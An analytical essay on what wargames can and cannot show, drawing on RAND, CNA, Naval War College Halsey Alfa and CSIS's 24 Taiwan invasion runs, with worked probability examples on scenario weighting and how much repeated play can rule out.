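A game can produce something new by pooling what different players know, by leading them to work out consequences nobody had traced, or by prompting them to act differently than they said they would. These routes differ in how much they depend on play and in how much anyone should trust the result.

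Pooling the players' knowledge depends least on the game itself. In the social scientists' Cold War Game, players representing the NATO allies worked out together when the United States might offer to share nuclear weapons and when the Europeans might accept. The staff judged this analysis one of the game's most useful products. Perhaps no single player could have written it, but the group might have produced it in a seminar. War on the Rocks (2014) reported a talk by Dave Anthony, who wrote the video game *Call of Duty: Black Ops*. To imagine future conflicts, Anthony had experts on different subjects debate openly. A game can even hinder pooling. In the North Flank Exercise, Averch and Lavin found that five-person teams with an hour to plan and no clear leader could not combine their views into a single plan.

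A RAND game about conflict in space pooled the knowledge of its players and its designers. According to Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, the team had a game-theoretic model of how such a conflict might escalate. Before paying for a program to run thousands of cases, they had experts play a short manual game to see whether people behaved as the model predicted. The team expected players to become more aggressive when they felt at a disadvantage, and players repeatedly escalated out of concern to "appear strong". But players also took actions to signal their intentions, regardless of the operational effect. The model had no such actions, and the designers immediately decided that it needed them.

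Schelling had been writing about signaling since around 1960, and the players evidently understood it. The surprise was that the designers had left it out. A good reviewer might have pointed this out, but reviewers have to notice that something is missing, whereas a player who wants to send a signal and finds no move for it will probably complain.

RAND's games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states are a better example of tracing consequences. Bartels reports that players realized "again and again" that the Baltic capitals are so close to the Russian border that NATO would need forces already in place to have a fighting chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a capital is 200 kilometers from the border, an attacking column averages 10 kilometers an hour, and a NATO brigade needs seven days to arrive. The column would get there in 20 hours, about six days before the brigade. Many players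 must have roughly known the real distances, which are on any map, and the real travel times, but never compared them because nothing had forced them to move a brigade and see it arrive too late.

Once somebody has done the subtraction, the conclusion no longer depends on the game as evidence. An analyst who distrusts the players, the umpires and the scenario can still check it with a map and a transport schedule. Traced consequences are therefore the most trustworthy surprises a single game can yield, as long as outsiders can check each step.

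Single expert games often can't reveal anything beyond what the players already believed. A former player of Cold War crisis games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the speed of a response often mattered more than its size. A platoon might be enough to confront the Soviets if it arrived within 24 hours. Otherwise you needed a company, and if the company could not arrive within 72 hours, you needed a still larger force. This may well be true, but it depends on how Soviet leaders would have reacted to a platoon, and in the games Americans and their allies decided that reaction.

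The most interesting surprises are about how players behave. W. P. Davison, one of RAND's social scientists, noticed that some players of the Cold War Game had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in their classes or publications and criticized Western leaders for timidity, but in the game were usually just as cautious as those leaders. A questionnaire would have missed this, because the players would presumably have given sincere but wrong answers about how they would act. This is hard for the sceptic to explain away, because if people don't know how they will act, a record of their actions can show something they didn't already believe.

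A gap between what players say and how they play shows that at least one is a poor guide to what they would do in office, but it takes other evidence to tell which. Davison thought that players felt a crushing sense of responsibility, as real leaders do, and the leaders they had criticized really were cautious, which suggests that their play was the better guide. Other games make players less cautious, as Rubel thought some naval games did, partly because no real lives were at stake. Davison's comparison was also informal. He did not count how many players changed, and a hawk who turned cautious is easier to remember than one who stayed a hawk.

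### Learning by living through a story

Some practitioners think most of a game's value lies in how it changes its players, rather than in any new facts it yields. Perla and McGrady (2011) argue in *Why Wargaming Works* that a good game gives players "synthetic experience", which they can draw on later even if the real crisis looks nothing like the scenario.

Perla and McGrady start from how people read fiction. Readers briefly believe what they read and sort fact from fiction afterwards, and they sort less carefully when they don't have to act on the information. Players do have to act, but within the story. The designers present a situation, and the players build the rest of the story through their decisions, which makes them responsible for what happens. Perla and McGrady say that players suspend disbelief twice, first when they take on a role and again when they use it to build the story.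 They call the result "story-living", as opposed to storytelling.

The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Perla and McGrady cite an experiment in which students read one of two accounts of how George Washington became the first US president. Students whose account created some suspense about the outcome took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, as if they had briefly doubted it. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much". The evidence that games are absorbing is better. In a survey of 77 participants in political-military games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, 65 percent reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. After one game there, a graduate student who was a staunch Democrat burst out that for the first time in his life he sympathized with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary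 of state.

The student may have learned something true about how hard Dulles's job was. But Perla and McGrady accept that if living through a story makes it convincing, it will make a false story convincing too. Their main example is Dark Winter, a June 2001 game about a smallpox attack in which former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infections, compared with 27 if each person infects three others. Perla and McGrady think the designers' figure was wrong and made the epidemic virtually unstoppable.

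Nunn later told Congress that he had "determined from our wargame" that public health had become a national security issue and that the country was unprepared. The country may well have been unprepared, and a game with a slower epidemic could have exposed the same gaps. But the scale of the disaster came from a number the designers had chosen, and two days of what Nunn called "simulated shock, stress, and horror" were no evidence that the number was right. Organizers of other exercises later applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to other diseases.

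Perla and McGrady's best example of the power of stories is *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism. President Bill Clinton read it in the late 1990s, and it reportedly affected him more than everything he had learned from official sources. After a White House wargame on the subject and a special cabinet meeting, he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The novel's greater effect is unlikely to have come from better evidence. Clinton did ask intelligence experts to assess the book's credibility, and it would be sensible to do the same after a frightening game.

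In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady want games to focus less on relative probabilities and more on consequences, because leaders too easily dismiss unlikely disasters. This is reasonable for rehearsal, since a mayor who has practiced for a smallpox outbreak will be better prepared if one comes, whatever the odds were. But a health minister dividing a budget between smallpox and influenza needs the odds, and an intense game about smallpox could easily make the division worse. Levine worries that plausible events will come to seem probable in this way, and the paper offers no real answer beyond asking designers to be careful with facts.

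Immersion also does not help players imagine what they would rather not think about. Perla and McGrady describe a "sanitary fantasy" in which nothing goes wrong and nobody misbehaves. They doubt that designers of a game about the Iraq war would have included anything like the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib. A Red team that could play freely might have helped, but they think even expert Red teams are "slaves to their own worldviews". Games do not always leave players better prepared, either. They note that a game the US Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina.

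### Comparing what players expected with what they did

Organizers could often tell whether a game revealed anything new if they wrote down what everyone believed beforehand. Bartels treats surprise as a gap between expected and observed behavior, and advises recording what both players and designers thought before the game and how their views changed.

In a strict version, each player privately writes down before play what they would do at each major decision, what they expect the other side to do, and which factors they think will matter. The designers do the same. Afterwards, someone who did not take part compares these notes with the record of play. If an idea was in one player's notes and ended up in everyone's account of the game, the players pooled it. If it was in nobody's notes, but an analyst can derive it from facts the players already had, the players worked out a consequence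 of what they knew. If ten of twelve players wrote that they would retaliate for an attack on a satellite, but only three voted to do so when it happened, they acted differently from how they had expected to act. The organizers would need individual votes to show this, because a cautious team decision may only be a compromise between bold players who disagreed.

Writing down an intention might make players stick to it, so some of them should skip that step. A second group of similar experts should discuss the same scenario for the same length of time without playing. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a surprise came from the game or from two days of thinking about the problem.

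Full tests of this kind on expert games are hard to find. The RAND space game was a partial test. Its designers had a model and a hypothesis before play and checked both against what players did, but they did not test what the players had expected of themselves. Davison compared players' conduct with their earlier opinions, but only informally. Researchers have also compared survey answers with play in SIGNAL, an online game about nuclear crises, but in an experiment with many runs rather than a single game.

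Green's role-play study is probably the best evidence that acting out a conflict adds something beyond thinking about it, since the students who played the parties were right about twice as often as those who only judged what the parties would do. The role players probably could not have done so much better if playing had revealed only what they already believed. But they were students, not experts. And because different students did the two tasks, the study can't show whether any of them would have predicted one decision and then made another in the role-play.

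## Games combined with analysis and exercises: the cycle of research

An idea that surprises the players in a game can still be false. Playing the game again is a weak check, since the same rules and often the same experts would shape the second run. Peter Perla proposed passing the idea to people who use other methods. When Perla and Branting wrote *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis* (1986), the US Navy relied heavily on all three but often treated them as unrelated, or even as rivals. They described a "cycle of research" in which the results of each activity are used in the others, and Perla returned to the idea four years later in *The Art of Wargaming*.

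### What each method supplies

In the cycle of research, analysis means operations research. Analysts build a mathematical model of a physical process, measure its parameters and calculate results. In a typical campaign analysis, they lay out a series of engagements, work out the expected losses in each, and then improve both sides' strategies until neither contains an obvious mistake. The result looks much like one run of a wargame, except that the analysts have corrected the bad decisions and averaged out luck. "There are no Chancellorsvilles in campaign analysis", Perla and Branting write, referring to the 1863 battle that Robert E. Lee won after dividing his army in front of a larger one.

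Researchers use wargames to study the decisions players make. An analysis can use the same combat model as a game, but it ends with the model's result, which players must then act on. Once the model has determined that two ships are sunk, the people studying the game want to know what the admiral does next and why. The number of ships lost is not a useful measurement. Researchers also cannot restore the starting conditions exactly, because players learn from each game.

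In an exercise, real ships, aircraft and crews operate against a simulated enemy. This produces measurements that games and analysis cannot, such as how long a crew takes to respond or how often a system works. But exercises occupy thousands of people and can cost several orders of magnitude more than a game on the same subject. Safety rules limit what the forces may do, the most senior commanders seldom take part, and the organizers usually simplify politics or leave it out. Thompson (1982), in *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?*, warned that exercises distort battle in ways that mean their results cannot be applied directly to real situations.

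CNA's *The Cycle of Research* (2021), a diagram from the center where Perla worked, lists what passes between the three methods:

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Analysis | Questions to explore |
| Wargames | Exercises | Recommendations to try with real forces |
| Analysis | Wargames | Theories to play out |
| Analysis | Exercises | Possibilities to try with real forces |
| Exercises | Analysis | The realities of warfare |
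| Exercises | Wargames | Practical limits on what players can do |

### Carriers and submarines

To illustrate the cycle, Perla and Branting ask whether aircraft carrier groups could operate effectively in a given area against a particular type of Soviet submarine, a question that mattered to the Navy in the 1980s. The steps below follow theirs, but the numbers are invented.

Analysts first calculate the chance that the defenders sink a submarine before it fires at the carrier. Suppose a distant barrier of patrols sinks 40 percent of the submarines that try to cross it, and the carrier's escorts sink half of those that get through. A submarine then has a 30 percent chance (0.6 × 0.5) of surviving long enough to fire. If three submarines attack independently, the chance that none of them fires is 0.7³, or about 34 percent.

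The Navy then plays a game with civilians playing the political leaders. These players refuse to let the patrols shoot until the enemy has shot first, so the barrier sinks nothing in the opening attack. The chance that no submarine fires falls to 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. The analysts had assumed that the barrier could shoot, and the game gives them a reason to calculate the case where it can't. The game does not show how likely real leaders are to impose that rule.

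Finally, the Navy practices the operation at sea, and the escorts sink only 30 percent of the submarines in mock attacks. With the barrier still silent, the chance that none of the three submarines fires is 0.3³, or under 3 percent. The analysts put the new figure into their model, and the designers of the next game can ask whether political leaders who know these odds would send the carriers.

The last figure is a conditional claim, and its parts have different sources. The restriction on shooting came from the game and the 30 percent from the exercise, so an officer who doubts the result can tell which part to check.

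Analysis, games and exercises are less independent than they look. Perla and Branting concede that analysts, umpires and exercise staff all use combat models, supplemented by military judgement, to determine the results of engagements, and that few modern weapons had seen enough combat to provide much hard data. If all three groups use the same mistaken model of a torpedo, their results can agree and still be wrong.

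Perla (2022), in *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning*, describes games, analysis and exercises as working together with real-world operations and history. This partly addresses the problem, because forces meet a real enemy only in real operations. Perla also extended the scheme to educating officers and officials, as a "Cycle of Learning".

### The US Navy between the world wars

Supporters of the cycle usually cite the period from 1919 to 1941, when students at the Naval War College repeatedly gamed a war with Japan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interwar Naval Experimentation Offers Lessons Today*, the college passed its assessments of these games to the fleet to inform the annual Fleet Problem, an exercise involving most of the Navy's forces.

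People also carried ideas between the activities. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the college's wargaming department, writes in a Hoover Institution essay that college staff umpired the Fleet Problems and served with the war planners in Washington. Largely through the efforts of an officer named Harris Laning, the staff also designed games systematically, collected the results and reported them to the General Board, which used the reports to decide what kind of fleet to build within naval treaty limits. Hanley adds that 99 percent of the Navy's admirals were graduates of the college by the start of the Second World War, so the officers who received a game's findings had generally played such games themselves.

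*Rolling the Iron Dice* (Perla, Ewell and colleagues, 2019) argues that the combination of technical research, fleet exercises and games played an essential part in preparing the Navy's leaders for the war. Logel thinks the games succeeded as experience that gave officers "habits of mind" for making decisions under uncertainty, rather than as analytical tools for prediction. He regards Perla's account as a product of the 1980s, when operations research dominated military thinking, and complains that advocates have described the interwar games to suit their own purposes.

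The two explanations are compatible, since a game can train an officer and also contribute to a report. But victory in the Pacific is weak evidence for either. Hanley notes that German and Japanese commands also gamed continually between the wars, and they lost. Games could also be slow to affect plans, as in the long argument over island bases on the way to the Philippines.

Better evidence would come from tracing particular ideas from a game in Newport through a trial at sea to a change in the fleet. Logel writes that ideas about new ships and weapons "learned or reinforced" in games reached the fleet. But if a game only reinforced an idea officers already had, the fleet might have tried it anyway.

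### Halsey Alfa

The closest modern equivalent is also in Newport, where a group of students and faculty called Halsey Alfa has gamed a near-future war between the United States and China since 2003. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports a talk in which Craig Koerner, one of the faculty, said the program was trying to replicate the interwar period. Halsey Alfa and Halsey Bravo, a sister group that studies conflict with Iran, have together completed more than a hundred games, according to *Building Warfighting Competence* by LaVopa, a naval officer who spent almost two years in the program.

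Adjudication in Halsey games draws on both analysis and exercises. When a player fires a missile, the staff consult tables based on real operations, exercises, weapons tests, campaign analyses and intelligence assessments. Players on all sides can see most of these tables. The staff use judgement in situations the tables don't cover. Koerner said that nobody really knows, for instance, what happens when a headquarters has too much going on and a vulnerable unit slips through unseen.

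The tables also draw on a book of combat assessments from earlier Halsey games. This is a sensible way to keep rulings consistent, but a figure in a current game may have started as someone's ruling in an old one. If later players and analysts treat that figure as data, its reuse will seem to confirm it.

Hanley describes how the group built one game on another. US intelligence agencies supplied an initial concept for how Red, the opponent, might fight. Blue learned that concept, but not its tactical details, and looked for the best answer. Red then adjusted to the result, and Blue adjusted again, with the aim of reaching a point where neither side could improve by changing its strategy. Games 10 to 14 explored one Red concept, games 15 to 17 another, and game 19 a third. Varying the details did not change the overall outcome of a given pairing of concepts, and Hanley infers that the factors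 governing the outcome are robust. They are robust at least within the Halsey tables, but a table that exaggerated the accuracy of Chinese missiles would also have produced the same pattern each time.

LaVopa says the real product of the games is a set of factors that most affect each side's prospects, though visitors often ask whether the United States wins. Over the years, he has seen passive missile defenses become more relevant, along with weapons that can penetrate enemy defenses while the ship or aircraft that launches them stays outside. Aircraft carriers, tactical aircraft based within 2,000 nautical miles of the fighting, and defenses that shoot down incoming missiles have become less relevant. He reports that nobody found fault with the analysis in more than 25 briefings to officers about to take senior posts on ships. This is a weak test, because the officers had only the briefing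 to go on. Trials of the missile defenses would be a better test, and the quality of the tables depends largely on how realistic such trials have been.

It is less clear how widely the group's findings spread. Perla, Ewell and colleagues say the program's games and technical analyses have influenced fleet experiments and exercises, and Navy decisions about future equipment and operations. Hanley wrote in 2017 that the Navy was adopting some of the inexpensive measures the group had proposed. The U.S. Naval War College's *Halsey Alfa Group* reports that results go to operational forces in the theater and to the most senior levels of the Navy. But LaVopa says officers at the briefings regularly ask why nobody in the fleet is sharing the information. He thinks the college and the fleet abandoned the interwar model long ago, and says less than 3 percent of the college's eligible graduates can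 join the Halsey programs each year.

### Davis's game in Seoul

Davis (2017), in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis*, describes a smaller cycle that does not use ships. Researchers first build a model from what they already know, then design a game to explore matters the model may treat too narrowly. After the game, they revise the model based on what the players did.

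Davis, a researcher at RAND, tried this on planning for a crisis on the Korean peninsula. The initial model came from existing theory. A game held in Seoul then explored which options decision-makers would consider, what criteria they would judge them by, and how they would deal with uncertainty. The game confirmed many aspects of the model but revealed shortcomings, so Davis added options and considerations to it.

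Suppose, for example, that a model gives the South Korean president two responses to an artillery attack, retaliating or doing nothing, and scores each by its effect on deterrence and on the risk of war. If players in a game ask to delay while they consult Washington, the model needs a third option. If they reject retaliation because it would frighten investors, it needs another criterion. Running the original model ten thousand times would not have revealed either omission, because it could only compare those two responses on those two criteria.

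The confirmations deserve less weight than the shortcomings. A game designed from a model is likely to steer players toward the options and concerns that the model contains, while an unexpected option comes up despite the design. Suppose the model has a 50 percent chance of being right about some decision. If it is right, players will behave as it predicts 90 percent of the time. If it is wrong, they will still do so 70 percent of the time because the scenario leads them there. Agreement between the players and the model then raises the probability that the model is right from 50 to only about 56 percent. Agreement would have raised that probability to 75 percent if players would have behaved as a wrong model predicted only 30 percent of the time.

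The new options are still hypotheses about what leaders would consider. Davis used the Seoul game to find them, so that game could not also test them, and the researchers would need new players. He reports one complete cycle, with more planned. Bartels describes a RAND project on escalation in Korea that used a series of workshops and games, and says the resulting model was far more credible than the first sketch would have been. That seems likely, but the workshops and games are evidence about how participants reason, and no real crisis has tested the model.

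Davis recommends the procedure when researchers already know enough to build a useful model. He thinks other approaches are better when no good model exists or when the main aim is to find radically new ideas. His later chapter on the method, *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, also connects it to running a model under many different assumptions.

### The dispute over who should do the testing

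In the October 2019 War on the Rocks article that described his office's wargaming studies, Jon Compton also attacked professional wargamers for not doing this kind of checking. He wrote that traditional practitioners sold a service in which they put experts in a room, divided them into teams and reported what happened. Sponsors could often disprove the results easily once somebody examined the assumptions, and one provider had told clients that it had the right to run its games as it saw fit.

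Compton wanted wargamers to take "analytical ownership", which meant designing a whole research project. Games would be one method among several, analysts would run models that could prove the games' assumptions wrong, and the final report would explain why the results came out as they did. His office's studies had worked this way. He said no research center, contractor or university offering wargames had shown the slightest interest in doing the same.

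Perla, Ewell and colleagues replied twelve days later. They agreed that many events sold as wargames were bad, and said Compton's procedure was exactly what Perla had meant by the cycle of research. They disagreed about who was responsible for it. They argued that contractors and research centers depend on sponsors for money and cannot decide what the Defense Department needs to know. They said CNA had tried to combine games with other methods whenever its sponsors were open to it, and that Compton's own studies had government sponsorship and leadership. In their view, defense leaders should pose the questions, pay for all the methods and judge what the combined results mean for their decisions.

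They also objected to Compton's standard of rigor. They argued that since the 1960s the Pentagon had judged every method by the principles of economics and the physical sciences, which were too narrow to capture what games contribute.

Perla and his colleagues are probably right about authority, since a contractor cannot send a fleet to sea to check an umpire's ruling. But designers should still list the assumptions that would reverse a game's result if they were false, and say what evidence would settle each one, because this work needs no such authority. Without such a list, even a willing sponsor won't know which tests to pay for. Leaving everything to sponsors is also risky, since an office that hopes to buy a missile has little reason to fund the test most likely to expose the missile's weaknesses.

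Compton later chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, where he saw the problems of combining a game with a simulation. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. The staff used a simulation to help determine which ships each side could find and track. The simulation required courses, speeds and other tactical details, although the game was meant to study higher-level command. The designers therefore had a few players make minute-by-minute tactical decisions while the simulation ran, and analysts had to separate those decisions from the ones commanders had made in their plans.

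Compton and colleagues conclude that such models are worth the cost when a game's questions depend on outcomes that human umpires cannot credibly produce. They add that wargaming organizations "cannot be the only source of validation", because the people who own the weapons and write the tactics are responsible for keeping the models accurate. This view is closer to Perla's than the one in Compton's 2019 article.

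A model used to decide outcomes in a game also can't provide an independent check on them. If a simulation determined that Red's submarines escaped detection, running it again afterwards will probably produce the same result. An independent test requires a different model or, better, measurements taken at sea.

### What the test supports

Bartels describes a game's result as a hypothesis for later work to evaluate. To check whether a surprising enemy move represents the real world, analysts might look for it in the enemy's doctrine and past behavior, ask a larger group of experts, or have real forces try it. They might also play a similar game with a different opponent to see whether the result holds in other circumstances. Bartels advises changing as little as possible between stages. If a model replaces the person playing the president with a mathematical formula and gives a different answer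 from the game, it may be hard to tell whether the formula is responsible.

This procedure can turn an idea from a game into a well-supported claim, but the support comes from the test. Suppose players in a game reopen a damaged port with a floating pier, and engineers then build one and find that it works in waves up to a meter high. The trial is the evidence for the pier, and it would be equally good evidence if the idea had come from somewhere else. The game supplied the idea and perhaps showed why a pier would be worth having, but a report that cites "wargaming and trials" as two sources of support is wrong to count the game as one of them.

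A test also supports only the specific claim it examines. An exercise can establish that a brigade takes four days to load its vehicles, but not that a government would order it to load them, particularly as exercises usually leave out political leaders. The cycle therefore works best on physical claims, although the main reason to play a game is to learn about decisions. To check claims about decisions, analysts mostly have to rely on history, doctrine and the opinions of other experts, which are weaker checks than direct measurement.

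Sometimes there is no exercise or relevant data, as with a nuclear war between major powers or a crisis over advanced AI. Games and models can still improve each other, as they did in Davis's study, but they can also converge without becoming more accurate. For example, an expert might guess that a cyberattack would disable 30 percent of a country's power stations. An umpire uses the guess in a game, the players plan around it, and analysts adjust their model to match the game. After a few rounds, the figure could appear in several reports that all depend on one guess. Recording the origin of every number would reveal this, but would not make the guess more accurate.

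Analysts in that position can still test parts of the problem. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear war, but officials can measure how long a warning takes to reach a head of government. If a game's conclusion depends on the warning arriving within five minutes and it takes twenty, analysts can reject the conclusion without simulating the rest. A successful partial test is much weaker evidence for the conclusion than a failed one is against it, because the untested parts may still be wrong.

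Practitioners' accounts suggest that completed cycles are uncommon even when forces and data are available. Appleget, Kline and Burks write that wargames are "far too often" not part of the wider cycle. They say a regional command's plan gets one game at best, which tests the commander's preferred course of action against the enemy's most likely one. Hanley says that most Defense Department games last between a day and a week and explore essentially one course of action. Secrecy rules and commercial interests discourage organizations from sharing details, even when several are studying the same war. At the 2022 forum that Burns and colleagues describe, David Sampson of the Naval War College called research across the Navy "siloed" and presented a shared database meant to remedy this.

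These are judgements by people who want more integration, not a count of how many games led to a test. Secrecy may hide some successes like those Compton reports for his office. But a sponsor who receives a report on a single game should not assume that anyone has tested its conclusions or will test them.

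## What repeated play under fixed rules says about probability

A sponsor who cannot test a game's conclusions at sea can still ask the organizers to run it again. Goldblum and Reddie think that enough runs might show which future is most likely. They reason that people do not always make the same decision in the same crisis, so one run cannot show how often they would make each choice. They add that even games held as a series often change between sessions, which prevents comparison.

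Dice games are the simplest example of why repetition helps. Rubel describes a board game from a Naval War College course in which a small Red force wrecked a larger Blue fleet. To reflect Red's weakness, the rules gave each of its rolls only a 20 percent chance of a hit (a one or a two on a ten-sided die), but Red rolled about five hits in a row. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player complained. The chance of five hits in five rolls is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. Anyone who saw only that game would have badly misjudged the two fleets. In a thousand games, each decided by five such rolls, Red would probably never roll five hits, and the usual result would be obvious.

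The chance of a fluke like this during a whole game is higher than 3 in 10,000, because a game has many rolls. In a hundred rolls, the chance of getting five hits in a row at some point is about 2.4 percent, or about one game in forty.

When a game is run only once, an umpire must decide whether a strange result is a fluke. In the Japanese staff's game before Midway, the umpires restored a carrier that had been sunk on a dice roll. Rubel defends them because the bombers involved rarely hit ships, though historians often cite the decision as arrogance. To make that kind of judgment, an umpire must already know roughly what the odds should be. Designers can also replace dice with a table that always gives the same result for the same force ratio, but then the game has no spread of combat results to measure.

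The designers wrote Red's 20 percent chance of a hit into the rules, so a thousand runs would reproduce that figure even if it were wrong.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

The best-documented public attempt to repeat a wargame comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most runs lasted about six turns, or three weeks of fighting.

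Rules decided nearly all the results. The team based some rules on past campaigns, such as the Normandy landings, and others on data about weapons. For example, when China fired a volley of 25 supersonic missiles at a group of ships, someone rolled a twenty-sided die. On a roll of one to six, no missile got through, and on a twenty, the whole group was lost. The team set these outcomes using a chain of estimates. It assumed that each interceptor had a 70 percent chance of stopping a missile and that the defenders fired two interceptors at each missile, so at least one would work 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.3²).

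Before each run, the team fixed a scenario, a set of assumptions such as whether Japan lets American aircraft fight from its bases. In the base scenario, each assumption took the value the team considered most likely. The other scenarios changed one or more of these assumptions.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base (3 runs) | Every assumption at its likeliest value | Two clear Chinese defeats and one stalemate leaning against China |
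| Pessimistic (most of the 24 runs) | A plentiful American missile cannot hit moving ships, often with further handicaps such as late US entry | Some clear Chinese defeats, many stalemates, no clear Chinese victory |
| Optimistic (2 runs) | Several advantages for the defenders, such as access to more Japanese airports | Two clear Chinese defeats |
| Taiwan stands alone (1 run) | The United States and Japan stay out | Chinese victory after ten weeks |
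| "Ragnarok" | Japan refuses the use of its bases, and China neutralizes American bombers | Chinese victory |

Running the game repeatedly protected the team from at least one bad inference. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast while invading Taiwan and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. Other Chinese strategies did much better, so Cancian and colleagues say that anyone who had seen only this run would have reached a "highly erroneous conclusion". Much of the variation in losses also came from players' choices. In the pessimistic runs, the United States lost between 90 and 774 aircraft, mainly because some American teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan and others held them back.

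Cancian and colleagues call their method "not predictive" and warn against treating the numbers as statistical projections, but they also say that a series of games offers insight into the distribution of outcomes. Their main finding is that China is "unlikely to succeed" if Taiwan resists, the United States joins within days and with its full capabilities, US forces can use their bases in Japan, and they have enough long-range anti-ship missiles. This is a rough conditional probability. It is compatible with "not predictive" if that phrase means only that the games do not show whether there will be a war or which conditions will hold.

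Some readers dropped the conditions. Task & Purpose, a military news site, called the game's casualty estimate CSIS's "prediction." The University of Navarra's *Conflict in the Strait of Taiwan* is closer to the finding because it presents the result as what "would most likely happen" if China invaded, but it leaves out the other four conditions.

### From scenarios to a forecast

In their summary on the CSIS website, Cancian and Heginbotham say that the defenders won "in most scenarios". This is true of the games, but the share of the 24 runs that China lost doesn't estimate its chance of losing a war, because the team chose the mix of scenarios. China did badly in the base scenario, so they ran many pessimistic ones to see whether the result would hold. If they had played "Taiwan stands alone" twenty times instead, China would probably have won most of the games.

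The law of total probability shows what is missing. Let W be the event that an invasion succeeds, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be a list of scenarios that covers every possibility without overlap. If W happens, it happens in exactly one of those scenarios, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities that each scenario occurs and W happens in it. The probability that both s₁ and W occur is the probability of s₁ multiplied by the probability of W given s₁. Therefore

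P(W) = P(W | s₁) · P(s₁) + P(W | s₂) · P(s₂) + …

Games can help estimate P(W | s₁), the chance of success given a scenario. They cannot estimate P(s₁), the chance that the scenario occurs, because the designers chose it, as they did the attack in the Baltic game.

To use invented numbers, suppose repeated games have established that an invasion succeeds 5 percent of the time in the base scenario, 20 percent in a pessimistic one and 95 percent if Taiwan stands alone. Three analysts accept these figures but disagree about how likely each scenario is.

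| | Base | Pessimistic | Taiwan alone | Chance that an invasion succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 70% | 25% | 5% | 13.3% |
| Second analyst | 50% | 30% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Third analyst | 30% | 30% | 40% | 45.5% |

To forecast whether China will take Taiwan by invasion next year, the analysts also need to estimate the chance that it invades. If the first analyst puts that at 2 percent and the third at 10 percent, their forecasts are about 0.3 percent and 4.6 percent. These differ by a factor of 17, even though the analysts agree on the result of every game. Without weights, the games imply only that an invasion's chance of success is between 5 and 95 percent.

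More runs would do little to settle this disagreement. If another thousand runs of the base scenario lowered its success rate from 5 to 3 percent, the first analyst's overall estimate of success would fall by 1.4 percentage points. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the base scenario to "Taiwan stands alone" would raise that estimate by nine points.

The base scenario may also be much less probable than its name suggests. Cancian and colleagues identified 25 variables, which would give about 33.5 million combinations even if each could take only two values. If each variable independently had an 80 percent chance of taking its most likely value, the chance of all 25 doing so would be only about 0.4 percent (0.8²⁵).

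Most of those combinations do not need separate weights, because many of the variables hardly affect who wins. In the optimistic runs, for instance, better American fighter aircraft made little difference because about 90 percent of American losses happened on the ground. American intervention and access to bases in Japan made a great difference. A forecaster can therefore concentrate on the probabilities of a few political decisions. Identifying those decisions is probably the game's main contribution to a forecast.

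Someone who controls one of those decisions does not need to know its probability. An American president deciding whether to defend Taiwan wants to know what would happen under each choice, which the games address directly.

### How much 24 runs can rule out

Even a probability within one scenario is hard to estimate from a few runs. Suppose a team plays the same scenario 24 times and China never wins. If the runs were independent and China's true chance of winning each one were 12 percent, the chance of seeing no Chinese victory would be 0.88²⁴, or about 5 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, the upper limit on China's chance of winning is therefore about 12 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a Chinese victory. CSIS ran its base scenario only three times, and three runs without a Chinese victory would leave the limit at 63 percent.

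These calculations require independent runs, meaning that once the true rate is fixed, a result in one run does not make a similar result in another more likely. Runs with the same players are usually not independent. In the extreme case, if each of four teams plays six times and makes the same choices with the same result every time, the 24 runs contain only four independent observations, and the limit rises from 12 to 53 percent.

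CSIS used a core group of players who had helped design the game, along with outside experts. The core players knew which strategies had already failed and could avoid repeating them. Each team of outsiders had a staff member to help turn its intentions into moves, and the project's staff judged how each run had ended. Cancian and colleagues had good reason to rely on people who knew the game, because real commanders know their own weapons and newcomers who blunder may be less realistic. They also wanted outsiders to bring strategies that the core group had missed.

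A player searching for good strategies should abandon one that has failed, but an estimate of probability has to include that strategy as often as a real commander would choose it. In 21 of the 24 runs, the Chinese invasion force landed in the south of Taiwan, where the defenses were lighter. This is good evidence that players found the south attractive, but weaker evidence that Chinese generals would choose it seven times out of eight, partly because later players could learn from earlier runs.

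Cancian and colleagues write in their summary that the same rules applied from the first run to the last, but they later mention slight changes along the way. For example, several players with experience in the Pacific pointed out that the United States keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea continuously, so the team added them. This probably made the game more accurate, but as a result the early and late runs were not samples from exactly the same game.

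Shared rules are a more serious problem than shared players, because new players and independent dice do not remove an error in the rules. Unless someone suspects the error and varies the rule, it affects every run. In the base scenario, about 7 percent of supersonic anti-ship missiles hit their targets, whereas in past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27 percent. The CSIS team knew this and tried a higher rate in some runs, which mostly hurt China because it had more ships exposed.

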